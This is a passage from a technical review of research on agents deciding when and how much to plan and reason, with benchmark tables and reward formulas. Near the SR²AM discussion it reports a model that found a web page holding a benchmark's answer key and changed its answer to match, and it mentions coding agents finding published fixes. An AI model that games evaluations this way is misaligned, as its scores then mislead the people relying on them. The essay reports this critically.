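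Letting the model remember earlier work helped more than any increase in effort. With reasoning off, the model scored 34 points higher in the adapted setup than it did at max effort in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), says the score rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent after the change, while the model used about a sixth of the output tokens. The official setup had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In the standard setup, some of the extra reasoning at high effort may be this repeated work.

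Astra's play is also evidence about planning. It kept notes on the games in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two colored mechanisms. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. In the adapted setup at max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, which would be hard to achieve by trial and error.

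This suggests that a model can learn to predict states and plan several steps ahead in ordinary text, without a separate planner. It counts against the strongest form of the control claim, that free-form reasoning cannot provide this structure. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in general terms, so the company may have trained the model specifically to keep such notes or to plan. The reasoning behind the near-perfect scores is also hidden, and the games follow fixed rules, unlike most real work. Zeng, Wang and colleagues also succeeded with an engineered approach. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they reached about 99 percent on the public games with older models that had to write each game's rules as a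 program.

OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, so its success does not show that planning needs longer text.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent in the adapted setup and about 30 points lower in the standard one. GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two setups differed by 37 points.

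## Training agents to decide when and how much to think

If agents waste tokens because nothing controls their planning, adding control should save tokens without reducing accuracy. Several groups have trained agents to decide when to plan, how hard to think at each step, or how to use a fixed budget. Their results test the idea that agents lack control more directly than the evidence on overthinking does, as long as the agents compared differ only in that control.

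### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues split each step of an agent's work into deciding whether to plan, writing the plan and acting:

$$\phi(d_t \mid c_t, p_{t-1}),\qquad \psi(p_t \mid c_t, p_{t-1}),\qquad \pi(a_t \mid c_t, p_t)$$

Here c is the context (the latest observation and the recent history), p is the plan and a is the action. The variable d is 1 if the agent makes a new plan and 0 if it keeps the old one. The formula for the usual agent has no such variable. A single language model still decides whether to plan, writes the plan and chooses the action. It starts its output with a plan tag when it makes a new plan, and otherwise writes only an action.

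The benefit of replanning is called the planning advantage. It is the average difference between the future reward V that the agent can expect with a new plan and with the old one:

$$A_{\text{plan}}=\mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t,p_t)-V(c_t,p_{t-1})\right]$$

$$C_{\text{plan}}=k_1|p_t|+C_{\text{latency}}+k_2\,f\,(1-Q)$$

The cost combines the plan's length in tokens, the delay and instability. Instability grows with the planning frequency f and shrinks as the average plan quality Q improves. An agent that keeps replacing mediocre plans may switch back and forth between goals without reaching any of them.

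Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in a survival game is on its way to mine iron when a monster appears. It can expect 2.0 more points with its old plan and 2.6 with a new one, so the planning advantage is 0.6. At 0.001 points per token, the penalty for a 100-token plan is 0.1. There is no penalty for delay because the game waits for the agent. If k₂ is 1, the agent plans at a quarter of its steps, and its plan quality is 0.6, then the instability penalty is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.1. The total penalty of 0.2 is less than the planning advantage, so the agent should replan. One step later, another new plan would add only 0.05 points, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should keep its current plan. If the agent planned at every step, the instability penalty alone would be 0.4.

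The agent never does this calculation. Paglieri and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to teach it to make roughly the same decisions, because badly timed planning lowers its scores.

### How often to plan

To measure the effect of planning frequency, they prompted Llama-3.3-70B to plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. They ran each version 100 times in two environments. The first, Crafter, is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as making tools. The second is a graph search in which the agent has to reach a target node but can see only nearby nodes.

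Performance peaked at an intermediate planning frequency in both Crafter and the graph search. In Crafter, the model scored 0.343 out of 1 without plans, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. In the graph search, the agent that always planned doubled back most often, which fits the idea that it kept changing its plan. But agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

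The best planning frequency varied with the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the graph search with no plan or about one at the start, while a smaller Llama model did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Some of Gemini's decline in Crafter was a formatting problem, because it confused the plan tag with its usual reasoning tags. These results show that more planning can lower an agent's success even when it has plenty of tokens left, but they do not support a general rule such as "plan every four steps".

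### Teaching the agent to choose

Prompting a model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it usually planned either at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. First, one copy learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70-billion-parameter model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, while the other learned from the same actions without the plans. Then both copies played Crafter and learned from their scores through RL.

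| Training | Model size | Planning | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70B | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| None | 70B | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| None | 70B | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Examples | 8B | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Examples | 8B | Agent decides | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| RL | 8B | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| RL | 8B | Agent decides | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Examples, then RL | 8B | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
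| Examples, then RL | 8B | Agent decides | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After RL without the examples, the agent that could plan scored lower than the one that could not, and it wrote about 21 times as many tokens. This is direct evidence against expecting good planning to emerge from task rewards alone, though it comes from only one small model in one game.

With the examples, the small agent slightly outscored the best version of the large model, at 0.387 to 0.379, and used 85 percent fewer tokens. The small agent had an advantage, because it had trained on Crafter and the large model had not. Without planning, the large model scored 0.343 with only 560 tokens.

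The fairer comparison is between the two small agents that went through both stages. The one with plans scored 0.387, and the one without scored 0.298. This shows the value of having plans, but it doesn't isolate the value of choosing when to make them, because the researchers did not train a third agent to plan on a fixed schedule.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the agent learned to time its planning well. During RL, it planned less often and more briefly while its score rose. According to GPT-5 mini, which judged the runs, the share of plans the agent completed within 15 steps rose from 16 percent before RL to 20 percent after, and the share it dropped for a good reason, such as a new threat, rose from 35 to 41 percent. About two-fifths of the plans still fell into neither group.

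Penalizing agents for planning had mixed results. In early runs with penalties for frequent planning and long responses, agents often stopped planning entirely, so Paglieri and colleagues removed the penalties. In a later comparison, a penalty of 0.001 or 0.005 points per token reduced planning but hardly affected the score. They suggest that well-trained agents no longer need to write out much of their planning. Alternatively, many of the plans may never have been necessary.

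Another advantage of written plans is that a person can replace them. Following human-written plans, the agent completed the game by mining a diamond, which it never did alone. This took about 20 attempts.

### Putting a price on tokens

Other methods control how much a model reasons. The simplest subtracts a charge for every token from the reward:

$$G = R-\lambda L$$

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. An alternative is to penalize length only when the answer is right, so that G = R(1 − λL). The table shows average rewards under both rules for two invented tasks, one easy and one hard, with λ = 0.00002.

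| Task | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | All answers charged | Only right answers charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 95% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Easy | 5,000 | 96% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 20,000 | 40% | 0.00 | 0.24 |

On the easy task, short reasoning gets the higher reward under both rules and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. On the hard task, penalizing the length of every answer also favors short reasoning, and accuracy falls from 40 to 10 percent. A long attempt that fails gets a reward of −0.4, so the model learns to give up early. Penalizing the length of only correct answers removes this incentive, as long as the penalty is small enough. At 0.00005 per token, a correct answer of 20,000 tokens would get a reward of zero, so short reasoning would again get the higher reward.

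Cutting every chain of thought by the same proportion causes similar problems. In *Thinking Economically*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on the math problems in GSM8K dropped sharply when an existing method kept a smaller share of the tokens. On MATH-500, harder problems needed more steps, and accuracy improved when the model could write more on difficult steps. Their own method first predicts whether a problem needs a short, medium or long solution, then adds a range of step counts to the prompt. They report that it is more accurate than ordinary chain of thought and uses fewer tokens.

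### Token costs in leading models

Developers of several leading open models now penalize token use during training. As Sun and colleagues describe, DeepSeek trained specialist versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties, then trained one model to imitate them. For Kimi K3, Moonshot penalized runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem, counting both reasoning and tool-call text. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling an effort value during RL and penalized it for each token. In use, a system message sets Inkling's effort level, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in notes on the model.

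Training therefore now includes some penalty on length for these models, but the penalty controls only the amount of text, not the planning in it. Sun and colleagues also point out that such training does not guarantee that a higher effort setting will do better than a lower one on a particular task.

### Choosing the effort for each step

A single effort setting applies to every step of a run, even though opening a web page takes less thought than working out how a complicated site is organized. *ARES* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, called a router, to choose low, medium or high effort before each step. The agent was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

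To create training examples, they took successful runs and repeated each step three times at every effort level. They then labeled each step with the lowest level that produced the right action all three times. The router learned to write a few sentences about the situation and then predict the label.

For customer-service tasks, they added a round of RL. A successful run scored 5 points minus the average penalty across its steps, which was 0.2 for a low-effort step, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. Failed runs had no penalty, so the router could not raise its reward by using less effort on runs that failed. The rule can still favor saving tokens over accuracy. A successful run scores 4.0 at high effort throughout and 4.8 at low effort, so low effort scores higher on average even if it cuts the success rate from 60 to 51 percent.

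The table gives the share of tasks solved, with total reasoning tokens in parentheses. The first two columns cover customer-service tasks, and the others cover research in a fixed set of documents and tasks on realistic websites.

| Effort | Retail | Airline | Research | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium throughout | 47.3% (137k) | 42.0% (98k) | 34.0% (538k) | 42.6% (538k) |
| High throughout | 54.8% (1,007k) | 38.0% (873k) | 42.7% (1,841k) | 45.0% (2,763k) |
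| Random at each step | 43.5% (359k) | 34.0% (521k) | 30.7% (392k) | 40.3% (857k) |
| Gemini 3 Pro chooses | 46.1% (128k) | 36.0% (239k) | 37.3% (1,144k) | 41.9% (1,164k) |
| Router, examples only | 54.8% (652k) | 36.0% (678k) | 41.3% (1,071k) | 46.5% (1,512k) |
| Router, examples and RL | 58.5% (476k) | 42.0% (133k) | not tested | not tested |

The router trained only on examples used 35 percent fewer reasoning tokens on retail tasks than high effort throughout, 42 percent fewer on research and 45 percent fewer on websites. Its success rate stayed within two points of the high-effort rate. RL increased the retail saving to 53 percent. We would expect these results if the control claim is correct.

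Some of the saving doesn't depend on choosing the effort level well, though. A user could get the same token count by randomly assigning some tasks to medium effort and others to high. That would solve about 52, 38 and 44 percent of retail, research and website tasks, compared with the router's 54.8, 41.3 and 46.5 percent. The router's choices therefore seem to add about three or four points, and eight on retail after RL. Each gap amounts to only a few tasks, but the router does better in every comparison.

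A fixed medium-effort setting solved as many airline tasks as the RL-trained router and used fewer tokens.

A user's bill may also shrink by a much smaller percentage than the reasoning tokens do. If reasoning accounts for at most 15 percent of the cost, as on DeepSWE, halving the reasoning tokens lowers the bill by no more than about 8 percent.

### Skipping thoughts altogether

An agent can also skip its reasoning at some steps. Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Omit*, first tested where this does harm. They had an 8-billion-parameter model shop in WebShop, deleted its thought at one turn and let it continue. Deleting a thought from the middle of the run improved accuracy and saved tokens, but deleting the first or one of the last lowered accuracy, probably because the first contains the overall plan and the last ones tie the results together.

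They then trained the model to leave out thoughts and to remove old tool results from its context. The reward gave success a weight of 0.8 and the share of tokens saved a weight of 0.2. A failed run got no reward for saving tokens. The trained agent left out thoughts or tool results in three or four turns per run, mostly in the middle. Removing old tool results matters because they took up 52 percent of the tokens in WebShop, more than the thoughts did, and a method that only shortens reasoning leaves them in place.

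*AdaptR1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to skip thoughts while it searched for answers to questions that often need several facts. The model received a bonus for skipping only if its answer was good enough. With one search system, average thinking fell 70 percent, from 102 to 31 tokens, while the answer score rose from 59.3 to 60.7. With another, thinking fell 31 percent and the score rose from 43.8 to 50.7.

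These agents had little reasoning to cut, so the large percentages represent only 71 and 34 tokens. On three of the six question sets, the first agent's average was exactly 10.00 tokens, which is probably the length of the marker for a skipped thought. If so, the agent had stopped thinking on those questions. That would show the thoughts were unnecessary, but not that the agent could tell which ones it needed.

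*AdaptR1* also reports that overthinking occurs mostly in the early planning stages, whereas *Agent-Omit* found the first thought to be one of the most useful. The two papers used different tasks and different rewards. AdaptR1's reward weighted a skip at the first step nine times as heavily as a later one, which strongly encouraged the agent to skip early thoughts wherever it could.

### Working within a budget

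In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps and let it decide how to use it, rather than rewarding it for using as little as possible. The agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. The researchers trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on a simple grid game and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps. They used Dr. GRPO, so GRPO's length bias was not a factor.

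Two of the reward rules differ only in how they treat a run whose cost C exceeds the budget B:

$$G_{\text{gate}}=\begin{cases}R & C\le B\\ 0 & C>B\end{cases}\qquad\qquad G_{\text{strict}}=\begin{cases}R & C\le B\\ -1 & C>B\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of finishing the task within budget and will otherwise exceed it. If the agent continues, its expected reward is 0.4 under the gate rule and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under the strict rule. If it stops, its reward is 0 under both. The strict rule, which Lamb and colleagues adapted from Kimi K3, therefore trains the agent to give up on tasks it might have solved.

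The results fit this reasoning. Agents trained with the strict rule generally kept to their budgets best, but their success within budget averaged 6.0 points below the best method at each budget. The average gap was 3.3 points with the gate rule, 2.9 with a rule that combined two penalties for exceeding the budget, and 7.6 with training runs cut off at the limit. Each comparison used a single random seed, so the smaller differences mean little.

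Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37 percent of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step budget, even when told its budget. Training with the better reward rules raised success within budget, and the improvement carried over to budgets and tasks that the agents had not seen. After training, the agents also made more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps available and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32.

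Lamb and colleagues found that even with better control, agents generally solved more tasks when they used more computation, if successes that went over budget are counted. The user still has to choose the budget, which requires some idea of how difficult the task is.

### Judging difficulty in advance

Sun and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models choose effort levels poorly from a task description, and seeing the run so far does not necessarily help. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 chose the effort for each step of the retail tasks and solved 40.0 percent of them, using 132,000 reasoning tokens. Using medium effort throughout solved 47.3 percent with about the same number of tokens.

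The trained router did much better on those tasks, although it had only 1.7 billion parameters. Unlike GPT-5, it had a record of which effort levels had been enough for this particular agent. This suggests that choosing the right effort level depends more on knowing the agent's abilities than on general intelligence. Such knowledge may go out of date whenever developers replace the agent's model.

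An agent can also start with a rough estimate and correct it later. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) proposes that a programming agent estimate which files it needs, make the smallest plausible edit and look further only if a check fails. This resembles retrying at higher effort after a failure, except that the agent widens its search instead of thinking harder. In a simulation of 121 edits, the method cut costs by 85 percent compared with an overcautious policy, but by only 16 percent compared with one that already adapted how much it read. Every edit was within the simulated agent's ability, so the test could not show whether a low first estimate leads to mistakes on hard tasks. In a smaller test with GPT-4o on a real software library, unnecessary reading was less common, and the method was still the fastest at a similar success rate.

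## Separating planning from free-form reasoning

Deng and colleagues built SR²AM (Self-Regulated Simulative Reasoning Agentic LLM) to control how an agent plans as well as how much it reasons. Their experiments with it are the most direct test of whether agents are inefficient because their reasoning is undifferentiated.

### Three parts in one model

SR²AM divides each turn among three parts. A configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or skip planning. A planner writes the plan, which describes the current state, an action and the state that should follow, sometimes with further actions and states. An actor chooses the tool call or final answer. The formula for the usual agent has one variable, z, for all the text before an action. SR²AM's has two:

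$$p(a \mid s)=\sum_{u,c}\ \underbrace{p(a \mid s,c)}_{\text{actor}}\ \underbrace{p(c \mid s,u)}_{\text{planner}}\ \underbrace{p(u \mid s)}_{\text{configurator}}$$

Here u is the configurator's decision and c is the plan. In the first turn of the opera house example, u would be "make a plan". The plan c would state that the architect and the listing year are unknown, propose a search for the building, and predict that this search will return both. It would then propose a search for the architect and predict that this will return a date of death. If the first search went as predicted, u in the second turn would be "continue". If the page did not name the architect, the failed prediction would be a reason to replan.

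One LLM writes all three parts in a single chain of thought and serves as its own world model, so the parts are separated only by the format of the text. The larger version of SR²AM still reasons freely first, then adds either a plan or the words "Plan: None".

### Where the plans came from

To build the smaller version, SR²AM-v0.1-8B, Deng and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini act as the configurator and call separately prompted modules for planning, reflection and other tasks. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 4,845 successful runs.

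For the larger version, SR²AM-v1.0-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 reconstructed the plans from its own successful runs and decided at which turns the agent needed a new one. The researchers instructed it not to copy later search results, calculations or answers into a plan. They then added these plans to the original thoughts and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,787 examples.

Both versions then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded format as well as correctness. A right answer in the required format earned 1 point, a right answer in a faulty format earned 0.8, and a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.2.

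In the training data for web tasks, plans had at most two steps, because the results of browsing are hard to predict. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys research that suggests this was sensible. Trained LLMs can predict the next state with about 99 percent accuracy in structured text environments such as ALFWorld. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, all 30 steps of a 30-step prediction would be correct only 74 percent of the time. For web pages, researchers often have the model describe only what will change, and one study found that such predictions got worse fastest as plans became longer.

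### One run, turn by turn

One published run of the larger version answers a multiple-choice physics question from GPQA Diamond. An electron moves at 2 × 10⁸ meters per second, and its position is uncertain by 0.1 nanometers. The model has to estimate the minimum uncertainty in the electron's energy.

In the first turn, the model reasoned freely until it had a formula, ΔE ≈ ħv/(2Δx). It then wrote a plan in which it listed the known quantities, proposed a calculation in Python, predicted a value to compare with the four options, and made giving the answer the last step. The calculation returned about 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which matched option C.

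In the second turn, the model confirmed the order of magnitude with another derivation, wrote "Plan: None" and searched the web anyway, which did not help. In the third turn, it made a new plan to repeat the calculation, but the code failed because it lacked an import statement. In the fourth, it wrote "Plan: None" again and ran the corrected code. In the fifth, it answered C.

Deng and colleagues present this run as an example of a model adjusting its planning to the situation, and skipping the plan was sensible for a one-line code fix. But the first calculation had already determined the answer, and the three later tool calls did not change it. The configurator controlled whether the model wrote a plan, but it did not stop the model from continuing after the problem was solved.

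### Results against other agents

The table compares SR²AM with other systems by average accuracy and reasoning tokens per run on 11 benchmarks in math, science, data tables and web research. All of these systems could use tools.

| System | Parameters | Pass@1 | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR²AM-v1.0 | 30B | 71.3% | 5,518 |
| MiroThinker-v1.5 | 30B | 74.2% | 11,295 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 30B | 60.6% | 7,432 |
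| Qwen3-30B, SR²AM's starting model | 30B | 53.1% | 5,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, its teacher | 685B | 73.2% | 3,012 |
| GPT-5.4 at its highest effort | not public | 78.3% | 4,822 |

SR²AM used 51 percent fewer tokens than MiroThinker, which reasons in free-form text, and scored 2.9 points lower. About half of that gap comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where SR²AM scored 22.5 percent and MiroThinker scored 38.6 percent.

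The abstract reports token savings of 25.8 to 95.3 percent over competitive agents of similar size. The upper figure is relative to ASearcher, which used about 117,000 tokens per run. ASearcher scored 59.2 percent, just below the paper's 60 percent minimum for this comparison.

These agents differ in their training data and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the planner. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no separate planner, yet it was slightly more accurate than SR²AM and used 45 percent fewer reasoning tokens. It is a much larger model and may need less reasoning to solve the same problem, but its result shows that reasoning without a separate planner does not have to be long. SR²AM was 18 points more accurate than the Qwen3 model it started from and used about as many tokens, but much of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger teacher.

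### Does the planner keep reasoning short during training?

Deng and colleagues tested the planner's effect on training by giving the smaller SR²AM and plain Qwen3-8B 400 steps of reinforcement learning each. SR²AM ended at 56.2 percent, while Qwen3-8B peaked at step 200 and ended at 47.6 percent. Meanwhile, Qwen3-8B's reasoning kept getting longer, and the share of its runs that overflowed the context window rose to 22.4 percent, whereas SR²AM's runs rarely overflowed.

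The paper attributes the difference to SR²AM's structure and describes a dramatic increase in the token use of the plain model, Qwen3-8B. But both models' reasoning grew by about the same number of tokens during reinforcement learning, and SR²AM's grew more in percentage terms. SR²AM went from roughly 2,100 to 3,600 tokens. Qwen3-8B started at about 4,100 and must have finished at about 5,500, since SR²AM used 34.1 percent fewer tokens at the end. SR²AM's reasoning was already shorter when reinforcement learning began.

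The training formula may have contributed to the growth in both models. It was a version of GRPO with the length bias that Liu and colleagues identified.

The accuracy gap may depend heavily on the size of the context window, which was 40,960 tokens. If every run that overflowed the window failed, Qwen3-8B was right in about 61 percent of the runs that fit. Those runs probably involved easier questions, so this does not show that it is the better model. But it would have matched SR²AM's accuracy if it had solved 38 percent of the runs that overflowed. The researchers also seem to have allowed Qwen3-8B longer responses, which could have made overflow more likely.

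The two models also started from different points, because SR²AM had already trained on o4-mini's successful runs. A separate test without reinforcement learning addressed this by training copies of Qwen3-8B on 800 to 3,200 examples based on o4-mini's work, either in SR²AM's format or with free-form reasoning. The copies trained on SR²AM's format scored 1.2 to 3.5 points higher at every training-set size.

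This result supports the structure, but the free-form examples were a poor substitute for real reasoning because only o4-mini's actions were available, and GPT-4.1 made up thoughts to go with them. Other features of the data also mattered more than the structure. When a different model produced the structured examples, doubling their number from 1,600 to 3,200 raised accuracy from 60.9 to 72.9 percent.

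### Removing one part at a time

The paper's ablation, which removes one part of the design at a time, is a better test of the control claim. Deng and colleagues changed the larger model's training examples and ran each version three times on 330 questions, or 990 runs per version. All rows except the last show results before reinforcement learning.

| Training examples | Pass@1 | Reasoning tokens |
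|---|---|---|
| Full design | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans as ordinary text, without the state–action–state structure | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| A plan at every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| No limit on the length of web plans | 65.3% | 4,829 |
| Plans without free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| The teacher's original reasoning, without added plans | 65.3% | 3,844 |
| Full design after reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 5,414 |

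Removing the structured prediction of states lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. If all runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two versions would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.66\times0.34}{990}}\approx 2.1\text{ points}$$

The runs are not independent, because every version answered the same questions three times. A rough correction, based on how consistently the model solved the same question, lowers the standard error to about 1.3 points at best, so chance could easily produce a difference of 1.4 points. All the alternatives scored below the full design, but this adds little support because every comparison uses the full design's 66.6 percent. If that score was slightly lucky, all the alternatives would look worse.

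The comparison with a model that imitates the teacher's original reasoning is the closest to a fair test of the control claim, because the underlying model, teacher and tools are the same. Adding plans raised accuracy by 1.3 points, which again could be due to chance, and increased reasoning tokens by 28 percent. At this stage of training, separating out the plans made the agent less efficient. The paper does not report results for the imitating model after reinforcement learning, so there is no result without a planner to compare with the 72.8 percent.

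The configurator saved some tokens. Forcing a plan at every turn increased reasoning by 11 percent without improving accuracy, which is evidence that regulating when to plan helps modestly.

Removing free-form reasoning lowered the agent's score by 19.8 points, far more than chance could explain. It also removed three-quarters of the tokens, so the result does not show whether the drop came from losing the content of that reasoning or just the extra computation. Either way, most of this agent's ability depended on the free-form text.

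### Longer plans, but mostly one step

Reinforcement learning made the larger model's plans 22.8 percent longer on average, while the share of turns with a new plan rose by only two percentage points. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to plan further ahead instead of more often.

Plans of two or more steps started from a low base, however, rising from 5.3 to 14.9 percent of turns, while turns without a plan fell from 15.6 to 13.6 percent. Even after training, about 71 percent of turns had a one-step plan. Accuracy rose over the same period, but the experiment does not show that longer plans caused the increase. The researchers also did not check how often the predicted states occurred or whether the configurator chose the right moments to plan.

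The paper's example runs show how anticipating a problem can help and how it can go wrong. One question asked how many nonindigenous crocodiles were found in Florida from 2000 through 2020, according to a government database. Models without reinforcement learning counted seven in the database and gave that answer, which the benchmark marks wrong. After reinforcement learning, SR²AM also counted seven, but its plan included another check. That check led to a web page with the benchmark's answers, and the model changed its answer to six. The model had found the answer key, much as coding agents at high effort found the published fixes, although the paper describes this as cross-validation against an authoritative source.

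In another question, the models had to find the French equivalent of the Gaulish name "Odobeccus". All of them found the answer in their first search. The model that imitated the teacher's original reasoning accepted it and finished in 11 messages. SR²AM, after reinforcement learning, planned one verification after another, took 73 messages and was then marked wrong for leaving out the hyphens. The researchers acknowledge that SR²AM still needs to learn when to stop planning.

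### Planning habits and written plans

An agent can also learn to work in a planned way without writing a separate plan. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes explicit planning, which produces a plan before the agent acts, from implicit planning, the habits that determine how the agent breaks up a task, when it stops exploring and how it responds to failure. DCAS is a program that connects different language models to coding agents such as Claude Code without changing the agent software.

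They first used the same model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, for every task and varied the source of its plan. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it solved 42.8 percent without a plan, 48.2 percent with its own and 57.8 percent with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good plan can help a lot, but the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the other model began. Some of the 15-point gain over no plan may therefore come from a stronger model having already found the bug, rather than from having a plan.

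Thangarajah and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-Coder on 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7, one on only the planning phase of each run and the other on both planning and execution.

| Training | No written plan | Model writes its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning phase only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

Training on the planning phase raised accuracy by 11 points even when the model did not write a plan. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to plan implicitly. Writing a plan helped only the copy of the model that had also been trained on examples of plans being carried out. Its accuracy rose by three points, a difference that could be chance on 500 tasks.

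If this reading is right, an agent can get much of the value of planning from its ordinary behavior, without a separate planning stage at each turn. GPT-6 Astra's self-written world models also support this. But the planning phase also contains many examples of navigating code with Claude Code's tools, and the model may simply have learned to use those tools. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a copy of the model on execution alone or match the amount of training text, which would help to distinguish these explanations. They also did not measure efficiency.

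The gains carried over to other agent software but were smaller. In OpenCode, the copy trained on both phases scored 49.4 percent using its own plans, compared with 46.0 percent for the untrained model without plans. In mini-swe-agent, a minimal program with no planning phase, the trained copy scored 42.4 percent and the untrained model 35.4 percent.

### The format of foresight without the ability

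A model can learn to fill in a plan template without getting better at prediction. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the format-capability gap. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a look-ahead block before each action, listing the steps it expected, a few keywords and how confident it was of success. After fine-tuning on examples, the model followed the format 99.86 percent of the time on search tasks, but it was slightly less accurate than a model trained without the blocks.

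In one failure, the block contained only the claim, with 100 percent confidence, that a search would "provide a direct answer". This was worded as a prediction but gave no information about what the search might find.

The researchers then moved the prediction training to an earlier stage, before fine-tuning. They took 200 billion tokens of agent runs, had an LLM insert summaries of later events into some of the runs, and trained the model on the result. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of search questions.

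| Earlier training | Later training | Without look-ahead blocks | With look-ahead blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent runs | Examples | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| Ordinary agent runs | Examples, then RL | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| Runs with summaries of the future | Examples | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| Runs with summaries of the future | Examples, then RL | 45.2% | 49.1% |

After reinforcement learning, the blocks added 0.9 points for the model with ordinary earlier training and 3.9 points for the model that had practiced prediction. This is better evidence for structured foresight than SR²AM's ablation, because both models in the last row had the same earlier training. The benefit was much smaller in math, where the corresponding scores were 27.8 and 28.4 percent.

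A further change to the rewards raised the search score to 50.6 percent. The model earned points when its keywords later appeared in the run and when its stated confidence matched the outcome:

$$R_{\text{confidence}} = I-(q-I)^2$$

Here q is the confidence, and I is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the model succeeds 60 percent of the time, its average reward is 0.36 when it always states 60 percent confidence and 0.20 when it always states 100 percent. For a given chance of success, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that chance, so overstating confidence lowers the reward. The training then used these confidence values as an additional signal for judging individual steps.

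After fine-tuning on examples, models with look-ahead blocks produced 18.5 percent more tokens on search tasks and 3.2 percent more in math. Predicting future states can make an agent more accurate, but saving tokens requires other changes, such as skipping plans or making them less often.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also supports training models to predict the effects of actions. In simulated worlds where agents combine items according to fixed recipes, models that learned to write out how each action changes the state handled long tasks better than models that learned to predict actions directly. The second group wrote no reasoning about states, so the result does not show that a separate planner outperforms free-form reasoning.

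### One full plan or a decision at every step

For some tasks, a fixed rule can save tokens without any training. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that choose one tool call at a time with agents that write out all the calls at the start and replan only if a call fails. Most of the tasks were questions about a structured database, such as whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. The full plan for that question is to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare the two employee counts. The plan lists the tool calls but does not predict their results.

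The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. The table includes two typical results and two of the exceptions, with accuracy followed by input tokens per question.

| Questions | Model | Full plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | GPT-5-mini | 90.1%, 21,144 | 91.2%, 97,239 |
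| GrailQA | GPT-5-mini | 80.4%, 11,224 | 78.2%, 25,665 |
| GraphQ | Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9%, 16,021 | 57.7%, 55,958 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-235B | 51.7%, 23,911 | 61.5%, 33,917 |

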